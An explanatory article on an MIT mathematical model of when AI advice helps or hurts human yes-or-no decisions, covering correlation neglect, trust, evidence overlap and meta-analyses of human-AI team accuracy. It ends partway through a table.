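# The MIT model of when AI assistance helps or hurts human decisions

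## What did the MIT researchers build, and why?

The MIT model of AI-assisted decisions is a mathematical description of a person who answers a yes-or-no question after seeing an AI's advice. It gives the conditions under which the person and the AI together are right more often than either alone, and those under which one of them would do better without the other. Kong, Lyu and colleagues presented it in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* in the first week of November 2026.

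Zewe's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), MIT's announcement of 30 November, gives the positions of the paper's six authors. Dingwen Kong, the lead author, and Liang Lyu are graduate students in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. Saurabh Amin is a professor of civil and environmental engineering there, Asuman Ozdaglar heads the department of electrical engineering and computer science, and Daniel Huttenlocher is dean of MIT's college of computing. Amine Bennouna, a former postdoctoral researcher at MIT, teaches at Northwestern University. The same six set out a first version of the theory in February, in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues' *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). That version centred on people who fail to notice shared evidence, and the November paper also considers how far they trust the AI.

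The researchers are due to present the work at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual meeting on machine learning. NeurIPS runs from 6 to 13 December 2026 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, with the main sessions from 8 to 11 December. MIT announced the work a little over a week before the main sessions.

Kong and colleagues' model is a set of equations, with a few adjustable numbers that describe the person, the AI and the evidence each of them has. People also call AI systems such as chatbots "models", but the researchers did not train a new AI. The AIs in the data they analyse, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, are existing chatbots from outside companies.

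### The puzzle

Studies of AI advice seem to conflict. Zewe reports that the six researchers reviewed the literature and found that AI assistance made people more accurate in some studies, less accurate in others, and made no difference in many. Amin and colleagues cite gains in medical imaging and customer call centres, but also an experiment in which radiologists' diagnoses got worse, in some conditions, after they saw an AI's predictions. On average across studies, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two partners alone, though the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* reports a reanalysis that finds this conclusion too pessimistic.

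The harmful cases most need explaining. In standard decision theory, extra information cannot make a perfectly rational decision-maker worse off on average, because such a person can always ignore it. If advice from an informative AI lowers accuracy, the cause must be how the person uses it. A theory of when AI helps therefore has to explain how people misuse its advice. According to Amin, "there was no clean modeling framework" that mapped the conditions under which AI helps or hurts.

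According to Kong and colleagues, whether AI assistance helps or hurts a decision depends on the AI's accuracy, how much of the AI's evidence the person already has (the overlap), and how the person weighs the advice.

MIT's announcement gives the example of a radiologist who has learned from training and practice what a fracture looks like on an X-ray. An AI may draw on information about rare patients this radiologist has never seen, and a diagnosis based on that information is new evidence. But if the radiologist mistakes a faint line on the image for a fracture, and the AI diagnoses a fracture because of the same line, then the AI "is just an echo chamber", as Bennouna puts it in Zewe. The radiologist may feel that a second reader has confirmed the diagnosis, even though both readings rest on the same piece of evidence.

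Economists and psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. It means treating two overlapping sources as independent, and so counting the shared evidence twice. The model also allows for a second mistake, misplaced trust. A radiologist might give the AI's evidence less weight than it deserves (undertrust) or more (overtrust), whether or not any of it overlaps with their own. The two mistakes interact, and sometimes the interaction helps the person.

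### Three possible outcomes

For any deployment of an AI adviser, Kong and colleagues compare the accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) of the person alone, the AI alone, and the team, meaning the person who makes the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They name the outcome after whichever of the three is most accurate.

| Outcome | Most accurate | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
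|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Team | 70% | 68% | 74% |
| Impairment | Person alone | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Automation | AI alone | 70% | 85% | 80% |

The percentages are invented for illustration. In the first row, the person and the AI each supply something the other lacks, and the team does better than either alone. In the second, the person would have done better without seeing the AI's advice.

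In the third row, the AI's advice raises the person's score by ten points, but the AI alone would have scored five points higher still, because the person sometimes overrules it when it is right. A study that compared only people with and without the AI would miss that gap and report a success. "Automation" here refers only to a ranking by accuracy, which leaves out who is responsible for mistakes, what the law requires, and what patients or customers would accept.

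### Prior, odds and the weight of evidence

The model describes all evidence in one currency, and the rest of the argument is hard to follow without it.

The prior is the probability of each answer before anyone looks at the particular case. For a disease, the prior is how common the disease is among the patients who come in. A probability can also be written as odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A 75% probability of "yes" is odds of 3 to 1, because "yes" is three times as probable as "no".

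A piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is "yes" divided by its probability if the answer is "no". Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of patients who have a disease and 20% of patients who don't. Its likelihood ratio is 3. If half of all patients have the disease, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the symptom raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If only one patient in ten has the disease, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the same symptom raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

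Multiplication is awkward to reason about, so statisticians take the logarithm, which turns it into addition:

$$\text{log-likelihood ratio} = \ln\frac{P(\text{evidence, if the answer is yes})}{P(\text{evidence, if the answer is no})}$$

The natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 3 is +1.10, and that of a ratio of 1 to 3, which is equally strong evidence for the other answer, is −1.10. Evidence that is equally probable under either answer has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of zero, so it doesn't affect the verdict. The verdict depends on the sum of the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithms for each piece of evidence.

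Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, works through a case of this kind, on whether someone called Betty is coming to pick you up. The starting odds are even, and three observations have likelihood ratios of 1 to 2, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. In logarithms to base 2 these are −1, +2 and +1. They add up to +2, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. (The choice of base changes only the unit. Kong and colleagues use natural logarithms, as in the formula above.)

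Kong and colleagues assume an even prior for most of their analysis and extend it to uneven priors in an appendix. Even odds have a logarithm of zero, so the prior adds nothing to the sum. The best decision rule is then to add up the evidence properly and answer "yes" if the total is above zero and "no" if it is below.

Pieces of evidence can be added up only if they are independent, meaning that once we know what really happened, one piece doesn't help us guess another. Two good witnesses will tend to agree because both tend to be right, and their evidence can still be added. But if they agree more often than their separate reliability would explain, they share a source, and the simple sum is too large.

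### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two witnesses support a claim that was equally likely to be true or false before they spoke. As with the symptom, each would support the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the support of either witness alone favours it at 3 to 1.

If the witnesses are independent, both support a true claim with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio is 9, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the claim is 90% probable. In natural logarithms, each witness adds 1.10, for a total of 2.20.

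Now suppose both witnesses are repeating what they read in the same newspaper. Whenever the first supports the claim, the second does too, whether or not the claim is true. The probability that both support the claim is 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is still 3. The odds stay at 3 to 1, the claim is 75% probable, and the second witness contributes a log-likelihood ratio of zero.

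The two witnesses' evidence can also overlap partially. If half of the second witness's evidence, measured in logarithms, came from the newspaper and half from something only this witness saw, the correct total would be 1.10 + 0.55 = 1.65, or odds of about 5 to 1 (84%). A listener with full correlation neglect adds 1.10 + 1.10 however much the evidence overlaps, and so always arrives at 90%.

The listener accepts the claim at either 75% or 90% confidence, so the mistake has not yet harmed the decision. It has only made the listener too sure. Kong and colleagues discuss the harms of overconfidence itself in an appendix, but their main measure is accuracy, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

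Counting the newspaper twice can change the answer when there is evidence on the other side. Suppose a document, independent of the newspaper, counts 5 to 1 against the claim, a log-likelihood ratio of −1.61. If the listener counts the newspaper once, the total is 1.10 − 1.61 = −0.51. The odds are then 3 to 5, so the claim is 37.5% probable and the right answer is "no". If the listener counts the newspaper twice, the total is 2.20 − 1.61 = +0.59, so the claim seems 64% probable and the listener answers "yes". Over many such cases, a listener who counts the newspaper once is right five times in eight, while one who counts it twice is right three times in eight.

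An AI can cause impairment in the same way as the second witness. Suppose a radiologist has seen a suspicious line on an X-ray (3 to 1 for a fracture) and has also examined the patient, who moves the wrist without pain (say 5 to 1 against). Alone, the radiologist weighs the two and correctly leans towards "no fracture". The AI has only the X-ray and reports 3 to 1 for a fracture, which is correct on that evidence. If the radiologist then adds the AI's report as though it were new evidence, the resulting answer is worse than the one the radiologist would have reached alone.

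Trust multiplies the AI's term in the same sum. If the radiologist is wary of the AI and gives its report a quarter of its full weight, the total becomes 1.10 + 0.28 − 1.61 = −0.23, and the answer stays at "no". The wariness has cancelled most of the double counting, even though the radiologist was unaware of it. But if the AI's 3 to 1 had come from something new, such as a pattern it had learned from thousands of unusual wrists, the correct total would have been +0.59, for "yes", and the wary radiologist would still have answered "no" by mistake.

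## How often do people with AI beat the better of the two alone?

In experiments that measured the person, the AI and the two working together, the team did better on average than the person alone, but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary a great deal between experiments, and one of the best predictors of how well the team does is whether the person or the AI was better alone.

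### Two tests of success

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "human augmentation" when a person working with AI does better than the person alone. They call it "human–AI synergy" when the team meets a harder test and does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Kong and colleagues call this second result "complementarity".

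Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks from a 2023 experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they improved with its help but still did worse than the AI alone. Participants classifying images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone.

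Only the bird task produced complementarity, although the AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the hotel reviews and 9 points on the birds. On the hotel reviews, the AI alone would have beaten the team by four points. Comparing people's scores with and without AI can't reveal this, because even when the AI improves a person's score, the AI alone could score higher or lower than the team.

Leaving out the AI-alone condition can also make an AI look less capable than it is. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to the chatbot GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But GPT-4 alone outperformed both the physicians who had access to it and those who did not, so the physicians made little use of what it could do. Without the AI-alone condition, readers could have concluded that GPT-4 had little to offer.

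Vaccaro and colleagues accept that beating the person alone is a reasonable standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. An organisation that can choose between the person, the AI and the team, and cares mainly about accuracy, needs to know whether the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well the person, the AI and the team each performed. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons, or "effects", because many experiments tested several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways.

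The experiments measured different things, so the researchers put every comparison on a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Leaving aside a small correction for sample size, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{team's average score} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much scores spread around their average. If it is 10 percentage points, a *g* of +0.5 means the team scored 5 points above the baseline. For the harder test, the baseline in each experiment is the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average.

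The pooled effect for teams was +0.64 standard deviations compared with the person alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 compared with the better of the two. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score about 6 points above the person and about 2 points below the better partner. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments are more likely to be published when the team beats the person. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

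The effect against the better of the two differed sharply by type of experiment:

| Experiments | Team against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. About 85% of the effects came from decisions and only about 10% from creation, so the positive estimate for creation is uncertain, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The MIT model is about decisions, so the negative estimate for decisions is the relevant one. In more than 95% of the systems, the person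 made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the model.

As the rows for who was stronger show, the average loss comes from experiments in which the AI was stronger. In those, the team beat the person by a wide margin (+0.74) but fell short of the AI. When the person was stronger, the team on average beat both. The typical failure was therefore automation. Impairment occurred in some experiments but was not the average result in either group.

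In their introduction, Kong and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as finding that human–AI teams "on average perform worse", without saying that the comparison is with the better of the two alone. They list it among results in which AI assistance failed to improve on the unaided person or made decisions worse. But the teams in the meta-analysis did considerably better than the unaided person. The model still has to account for both kinds of failure, but there is much broader evidence for automation than for impairment.

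Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, but their data can't test this hypothesis directly. The MIT model allows for a simpler explanation: people weigh advice in much the same way however good the AI is. Someone who gives any AI's advice modest weight can benefit from a weak AI and still perform much worse than a strong one would alone.

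These averages don't measure how often a person with AI beats the better of the two alone. An average can be below zero even when many teams succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between effects comes from something other than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. It may also be a poor guide to later experiments. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

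### The reanalysis: did people have a chance to learn?

The reanalysis that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in October 2026 uses the same 74 studies and 370 effects. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), since published in *PNAS*, Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the AI.

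Someone who never learns the right answers has no good way to tell how reliable the AI is or which kinds of case it gets wrong. Berger and colleagues re-examined the studies and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after making their decision. They also recorded features such as practice rounds and the number of tasks. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions, and those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 effects.

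The researchers then estimated the team's performance against the better of the two, with and without feedback, and did the same for the experiments in which the AI explained its advice:

| Experiments | Number of effects | Team against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
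| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, favouring a difference over no difference by only about 2.4 to 1. Among experiments with AI explanations, the odds are 21 to 1, and the last two rows differ widely. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can check, over many cases, whether the AI's reasons lead to right answers.

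Even in the most favourable row, the interval includes zero. So the reanalysis is fairly good evidence that teams do better with explanations and feedback than with explanations alone, but much weaker evidence that they beat the better partner working alone.

The favourable row is also based on few experiments. Only four of the ten studies with feedback used AI explanations. One of them, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, supplied 36 of the 98 feedback effects. Its participants judged the sentiment of beer and Amazon reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

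In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed that study and the ChatBench answers that Kong and colleagues also use. On average, Bansal's teams beat both the people alone and the AI alone. But almost all the gain came from people deferring to the AI when it was right, and on every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the result would hold for new review questions but not for new logic questions.

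None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues added each factor from the original meta-analysis to their calculations in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and the researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three datasets that recorded each decision, the researchers also found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

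The two analyses use the same data and the same hard test, which is whether a person with AI beats the better of the two alone. Both find that in the usual kind of experiment, which gives no feedback, the team does worse on average than the better of the two. Neither finds that explanations alone solve the problem. They disagree about whether those experiments are a good guide to what people could achieve with AI.

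How quickly and reliably people get feedback depends on their job. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a radiologist may learn only weeks later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn badly when feedback is late or unreliable, so the experiments without feedback may be realistic for some of the jobs in which AI advice matters most.

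### Do newer AIs change the result?

Most of the AIs in those 74 studies were classifiers and prediction systems rather than chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance. The system adds new studies as they appear. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

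Teams again beat the person alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). After the researchers removed outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the decisions it sampled about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the effects it checked.

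The two averages come from very different amounts of evidence. The 2024 review included only experiments that measured the AI alone, whereas *AutoAnalysis* also includes those that don't. Of its 1,955 effects, 171 (about 9%) include an AI-alone score. The other 91% can show whether generative AI improved people's work, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 9% may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

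Three large experiments from 2026 include all the necessary comparisons. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some participants had help from one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

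When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without chatbots had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used them, so people with chatbots did worse than either people or chatbots alone. The chatbots alone chose correctly what to do 56.3% of the time. People with chatbots did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than people without them.

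Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of them, often because participants had left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message was incomplete. Second, even when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The MIT model covers only the second loss, because it assumes that the AI already has its evidence and passes it on to the person intact.

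*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested over 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. On the main test set, the AI alone scored 68.9% and the majority answer of several people scored 49.9%. A rule that chose the human or the AI answer to each question, based on how confident each side was, scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

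They also let people see the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, against 37.7% for the AI alone. That is a large improvement over people alone, but the 0.6-point lead over the AI is effectively a tie, since the test set for this part had only 122 questions. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong.

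People and AI were more evenly matched in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, choosing material on which both people and AI make mistakes. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%, and Google's Gemini on about 63.4%.

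Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. When each person saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, the groups scored 61.7%, slightly below both the unaided groups and Sonnet alone. When Gemini broke each question into parts and left the uncertain parts to the person, the groups scored 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone and two above the unaided groups. Shi and colleagues do not attribute these small differences to the assistance, because they did not design the comparison to establish cause.

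Other studies point to exceptions in both directions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best chatbot alone outscored novices with chatbots on most tests, but the novices with chatbots clearly did better on one set of difficult questions. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that groups with AI assistance did no better than groups without it at checking whether published social science could be reproduced.

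### How much is there to gain?

A team can beat both partners only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Shi and colleagues found that the unaided groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have added those questions to Sonnet's 65.3% and scored 78.0%. This is a ceiling, since no real person or rule could choose perfectly, but it is far above the 61.7% that people reached with Sonnet's help. In Xu and colleagues' data, where the AI was much stronger than the people, the people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

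Some methods capture part of this gain. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and AI systems made on over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when a statistical rule combines judgements that people and AI made independently. The gains are much less reliable when a person sees the AI's advice and has to decide how much it adds to what they already know.

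## How does the model describe a person working with an AI?

In the model, five numbers determine how often a person advised by an AI gives the right answer: how much evidence the person has, how much the AI has, what share of the AI's evidence the person already has, how much the person accounts for this overlap, and how much they trust the AI.

For example, a person might have 10 pieces of evidence and an AI might have 8, all equally strong. The person already has six of the AI's pieces, so the AI can add only two, for a total of 12.

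### Cues and capability

Kong and colleagues call each piece of evidence a cue. For a question on classical mechanics, the cues might be the relevant physical principles, informative features of the answer choices, and patterns from similar problems. The person and the AI share many cues if they both rely on the standard textbook derivation, and few if they reason differently.

A cue is a noisy reading that tends to come out at one level when the answer is "yes" and at another when it is "no". The readings follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) around an average of μ₁ for "yes" or μ₀ for "no", with the same standard deviation σ in both cases. The further apart the two averages are, compared with the noise, the more the cue is worth:

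$$\theta = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In the example, every cue is worth 0.1, which puts the two averages about 0.45 standard deviations apart. A single cue is weak evidence, and someone who relied on just one would be right 58.8% of the time.

The cues are independent given the true answer, so the person can add up their log-likelihood ratios. The person's total is ℓ_H and the AI's is ℓ_A. Capability is the number of cues times the worth of one cue, which is τ_H = 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the person and τ_A = 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 for the AI.

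Capability translates directly into accuracy. If the answer is "yes", the person's total varies from case to case around an average of τ_H, with a standard deviation of √(2τ_H). If the answer is "no", the average is −τ_H and the spread is the same. The person is right whenever the total falls on the correct side of zero. Zero lies τ_H/√(2τ_H) standard deviations from the average, which simplifies to √(τ_H/2). The same reasoning applies to the AI, so for either of them

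$$\text{accuracy alone} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tau/2}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. For example, Φ(1) is 84.1%. For the person in the example, √(1/2) is 0.71 and the accuracy is 76.0%. For the AI, √(0.8/2) is 0.63 and the accuracy is 73.6%. A capability of zero gives 50%, the same as guessing. A capability of 2 gives 84.1%, 4 gives 92.1% and 8 gives 97.7%, so removing the last few errors takes much more evidence.

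### Overlap

The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{shared cues}}{\text{AI's cues}} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

The measure depends on whose cues are used as the base. The AI has 60% of the person's cues, while the person already has 75% of the AI's cues.

Overlap and capability also limit each other. The shared cues can't outnumber the person's own, so λτ_A can't exceed τ_H. If the person has 10 cues and the overlap is 0.75, the AI can have at most 13 cues. When λτ_A equals τ_H, the AI has every cue the person has, so no way of combining the two can beat the AI alone.

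Kong and colleagues put all of this into one statement about how the two totals behave together. Once the true answer is fixed, ℓ_H and ℓ_A follow a joint normal distribution with

$$\text{averages } \pm\tau_H,\ \pm\tau_A \qquad \text{variances } 2\tau_H,\ 2\tau_A \qquad \text{covariance } 2\lambda\tau_A$$

Both averages are positive if the answer is "yes" and negative if it is "no", and the distance of each from zero is the capability of the person or the AI. The variances are the squares of the standard deviations. The covariance measures how much the two totals' errors vary together, and it comes entirely from shared cues. In the example, the variances are 2 and 1.6 and the covariance is 1.2, so the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is 0.67.

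The model can define the overlap λ without counting cues, which matters because nobody can list the cues inside a chatbot. Among cases with the same true answer, when the AI's total is one unit higher than usual, the person's total is on average λ units higher. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't literally draw cues from a pool, but their results depend only on how the two totals behave together.

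### Does a more capable AI overlap more?

An AI can become more capable by picking up more cues, which will include more that the person already knows and more that the person doesn't. Suppose there are 60 cues for some kind of question and the person holds 15. An AI that draws 20 at random will on average pick up 5 of the person's, and an AI that draws 40 will pick up 10. The second AI is twice as capable, but for both, the expected overlap is 25% of the AI's cues.

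In general, each of the person's n_H cues has the same chance of being among the AI's n_A cues, namely n_A/N, where N is the size of the pool. The expected number of shared cues is therefore n_H × n_A/N. Dividing by n_A gives the expected overlap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \frac{n_H}{N}$$

The expected overlap equals the person's share of the pool, however many cues the AI has. Kong and colleagues can therefore treat capability and overlap as separate quantities and change one while holding the other fixed. For the same reason, a developer can't expect to reduce overlap just by making an AI bigger.

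Amin and colleagues argued in February that overlap should stay roughly stable from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5, as long as the models learn from the same kind of source, such as text from the web. They also argued that it can change if the AI gains access to a new kind of evidence or if people change how they work. For example, an AI that learns to read scans might add 20 cues to the pool of 60. If the person already holds 15 of those 20, the expected overlap rises from 25% to 37.5% (30/80). A doctor who stops studying laboratory results because the AI reads them will share fewer cues with it.

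Random drawing is a strong assumption. An AI that learns mostly from textbooks will pick up the cues held by people trained on those textbooks, and will overlap with those people more than random drawing would predict. Kong and colleagues accept that AIs with different training data, training objectives or designs can have different overlaps on the same questions, as the two chatbots in their data do. The result is best read as a reason not to assume that overlap rises or falls with capability.

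### How the person combines the two totals

The person multiplies each total by a weight and adds the results:

$$\hat{\ell} = w_H\,\ell_H + w_A\,\ell_A$$

As before, a sum above zero gives the answer "yes", and a sum below zero "no".

Kong and colleagues derive the weights in two steps. First, the person combines the two totals as a good statistician would, given what they believe about the overlap. That belief can be wrong. If the true overlap is λ, the person behaves as if it were α̂λ, where α̂ is their awareness of overlap. A person with α̂ = 1 allows for all of it, and a person with α̂ = 0 allows for none. Second, the person multiplies the AI's term by their trust, β̂. The weights come out as

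$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H - \hat{\alpha}\lambda\tau_A}{\tau_H - \hat{\alpha}^2\lambda^2\tau_A} \qquad\qquad w_A = \hat{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau_H\,(1 - \hat{\alpha}\lambda)}{\tau_H - \hat{\alpha}^2\lambda^2\tau_A}$$

For a person with full awareness and a trust of 1, both weights have the same denominator, which affects how sure the person feels but not which answer they give. The person therefore weighs each source in proportion to the share of its cues that the other source lacks. The AI lacks 4 of the person's 10 cues, or 40%, and the person lacks 2 of the AI's 8, or 25%. The best weights are therefore in the ratio 40 to 25, and the formulas give 0.73 for the person's own evidence and 0.45 for the AI's.

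The person should discount their own evidence as well as the AI's because the six shared cues enter the sum twice, once through each total. When the two sources are equally capable, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). As the overlap approaches 1, each weight approaches one half, so the shared cues count close to once in total.

The rule gives the AI's answer zero weight if the person already has all the information the AI has. In the reverse case, it gives the person's own answer zero weight, so they should adopt the AI's.

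### Why trust is not a belief about the AI's ability

Kong and colleagues chose not to model distrust as a belief that the AI is less capable than it is, because that belief would not change what a person without awareness of overlap does.

The AI in the model reports how strong its evidence is in each case. A weak AI mostly reports probabilities close to 50%, and a strong one often reports probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks the AI is weak will be surprised when it reports 90%. But if they also believe its reports are calibrated, meaning it is right nine times in ten when it reports 90%, they should still take the report at face value.

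The algebra confirms this. Suppose the person believes that the AI's capability is t, which may be wrong. They then expect ℓ_A to follow a bell curve around +t if the answer is "yes" and around −t if it is "no", with variance 2t in both cases. The log-likelihood ratio of the report is

$$\frac{(\ell_A + t)^2 - (\ell_A - t)^2}{4t} = \frac{4t\,\ell_A}{4t} = \ell_A$$

The believed capability t cancels, and the person gives the report the same weight whatever they think of the AI in general.

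Kong and colleagues therefore define trust, β̂, as an adjustment the person makes to the AI's report after all the statistical reasoning. A person with β̂ below 1 treats the AI as overconfident, and a person with β̂ above 1 treats it as too cautious. If the AI reports 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, a person with a trust of 0.5 treats the odds as 3 to 1, or 75%. A person with a trust of 2 treats them as 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

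Zewe attributes misplaced trust to people not being fully aware of what the AI can do. In the paper, however, the person knows both capabilities exactly and still gives the AI's reports the wrong weight. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy would correct a wrong belief about its capability, but trust in the paper's sense depends on whether they take the AI's stated confidence in each case at face value.

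The cancellation is exact only for a person who perceives no overlap, the case Kong and colleagues work through. For anyone who perceives some overlap, the weights depend on the AI's capability, so a mistaken belief about that capability would change their behaviour. If the fully aware person in the example thought the AI's capability was 0.4 instead of 0.8, their weights would change from 0.73 and 0.45 to 0.90 and 0.32. A fuller model would allow for both kinds of distrust.

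### Two benchmark people

One of the two kinds of person Kong and colleagues use as reference points is the Bayes-rational person, who has full awareness of overlap and a trust of 1. No other pair of weights on the two totals gives higher accuracy. The team is then more accurate than either partner alone, unless one partner already has all the other's cues, in which case the team is only as accurate as the better-informed partner.

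The other benchmark is full correlation neglect, with an awareness of 0. The formulas then reduce to w_H = 1 and w_A = β̂, so the person adds the AI's total, corrected only for trust, to their own. Unlike the Bayes-rational person's weights, these don't change with the overlap, so researchers can look for neglect in data on real decisions.

### How accurate is the team?

The team's accuracy follows from the same reasoning as accuracy alone. The weighted sum leans towards the right answer by some average amount and varies around it, and what counts is the ratio of the lean to the variation:

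$$\text{team accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{2V}}\right)$$

Here S is the signal and V measures the noise:

$$S = \tau_H w_H + \tau_A w_A \qquad\qquad V = \tau_H w_H^2 + \tau_A w_A^2 + 2\lambda\tau_A\, w_H w_A$$

The first term of V is noise from the person's evidence, the second is noise from the AI's, and the third is the extra noise from overlap. A shared cue that points the wrong way pushes both totals that way, so the errors reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling out. This third term grows with the overlap and with both weights.

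For the neglecting person with a trust of 1, the signal is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The three noise terms are 1, 0.8 and 1.2, the largest being the overlap term, and they add up to 3. Dividing the signal by the square root of twice that sum gives 1.8/2.45 = 0.735, so the accuracy is Φ(0.735), or 76.9%. The Bayes-rational person's smaller weights give a signal of 1.09 and noise terms of 0.53, 0.17 and 0.40, for a ratio of 0.739 and an accuracy of 77.0%.

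| Person in the example | Awareness | Trust | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI's evidence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
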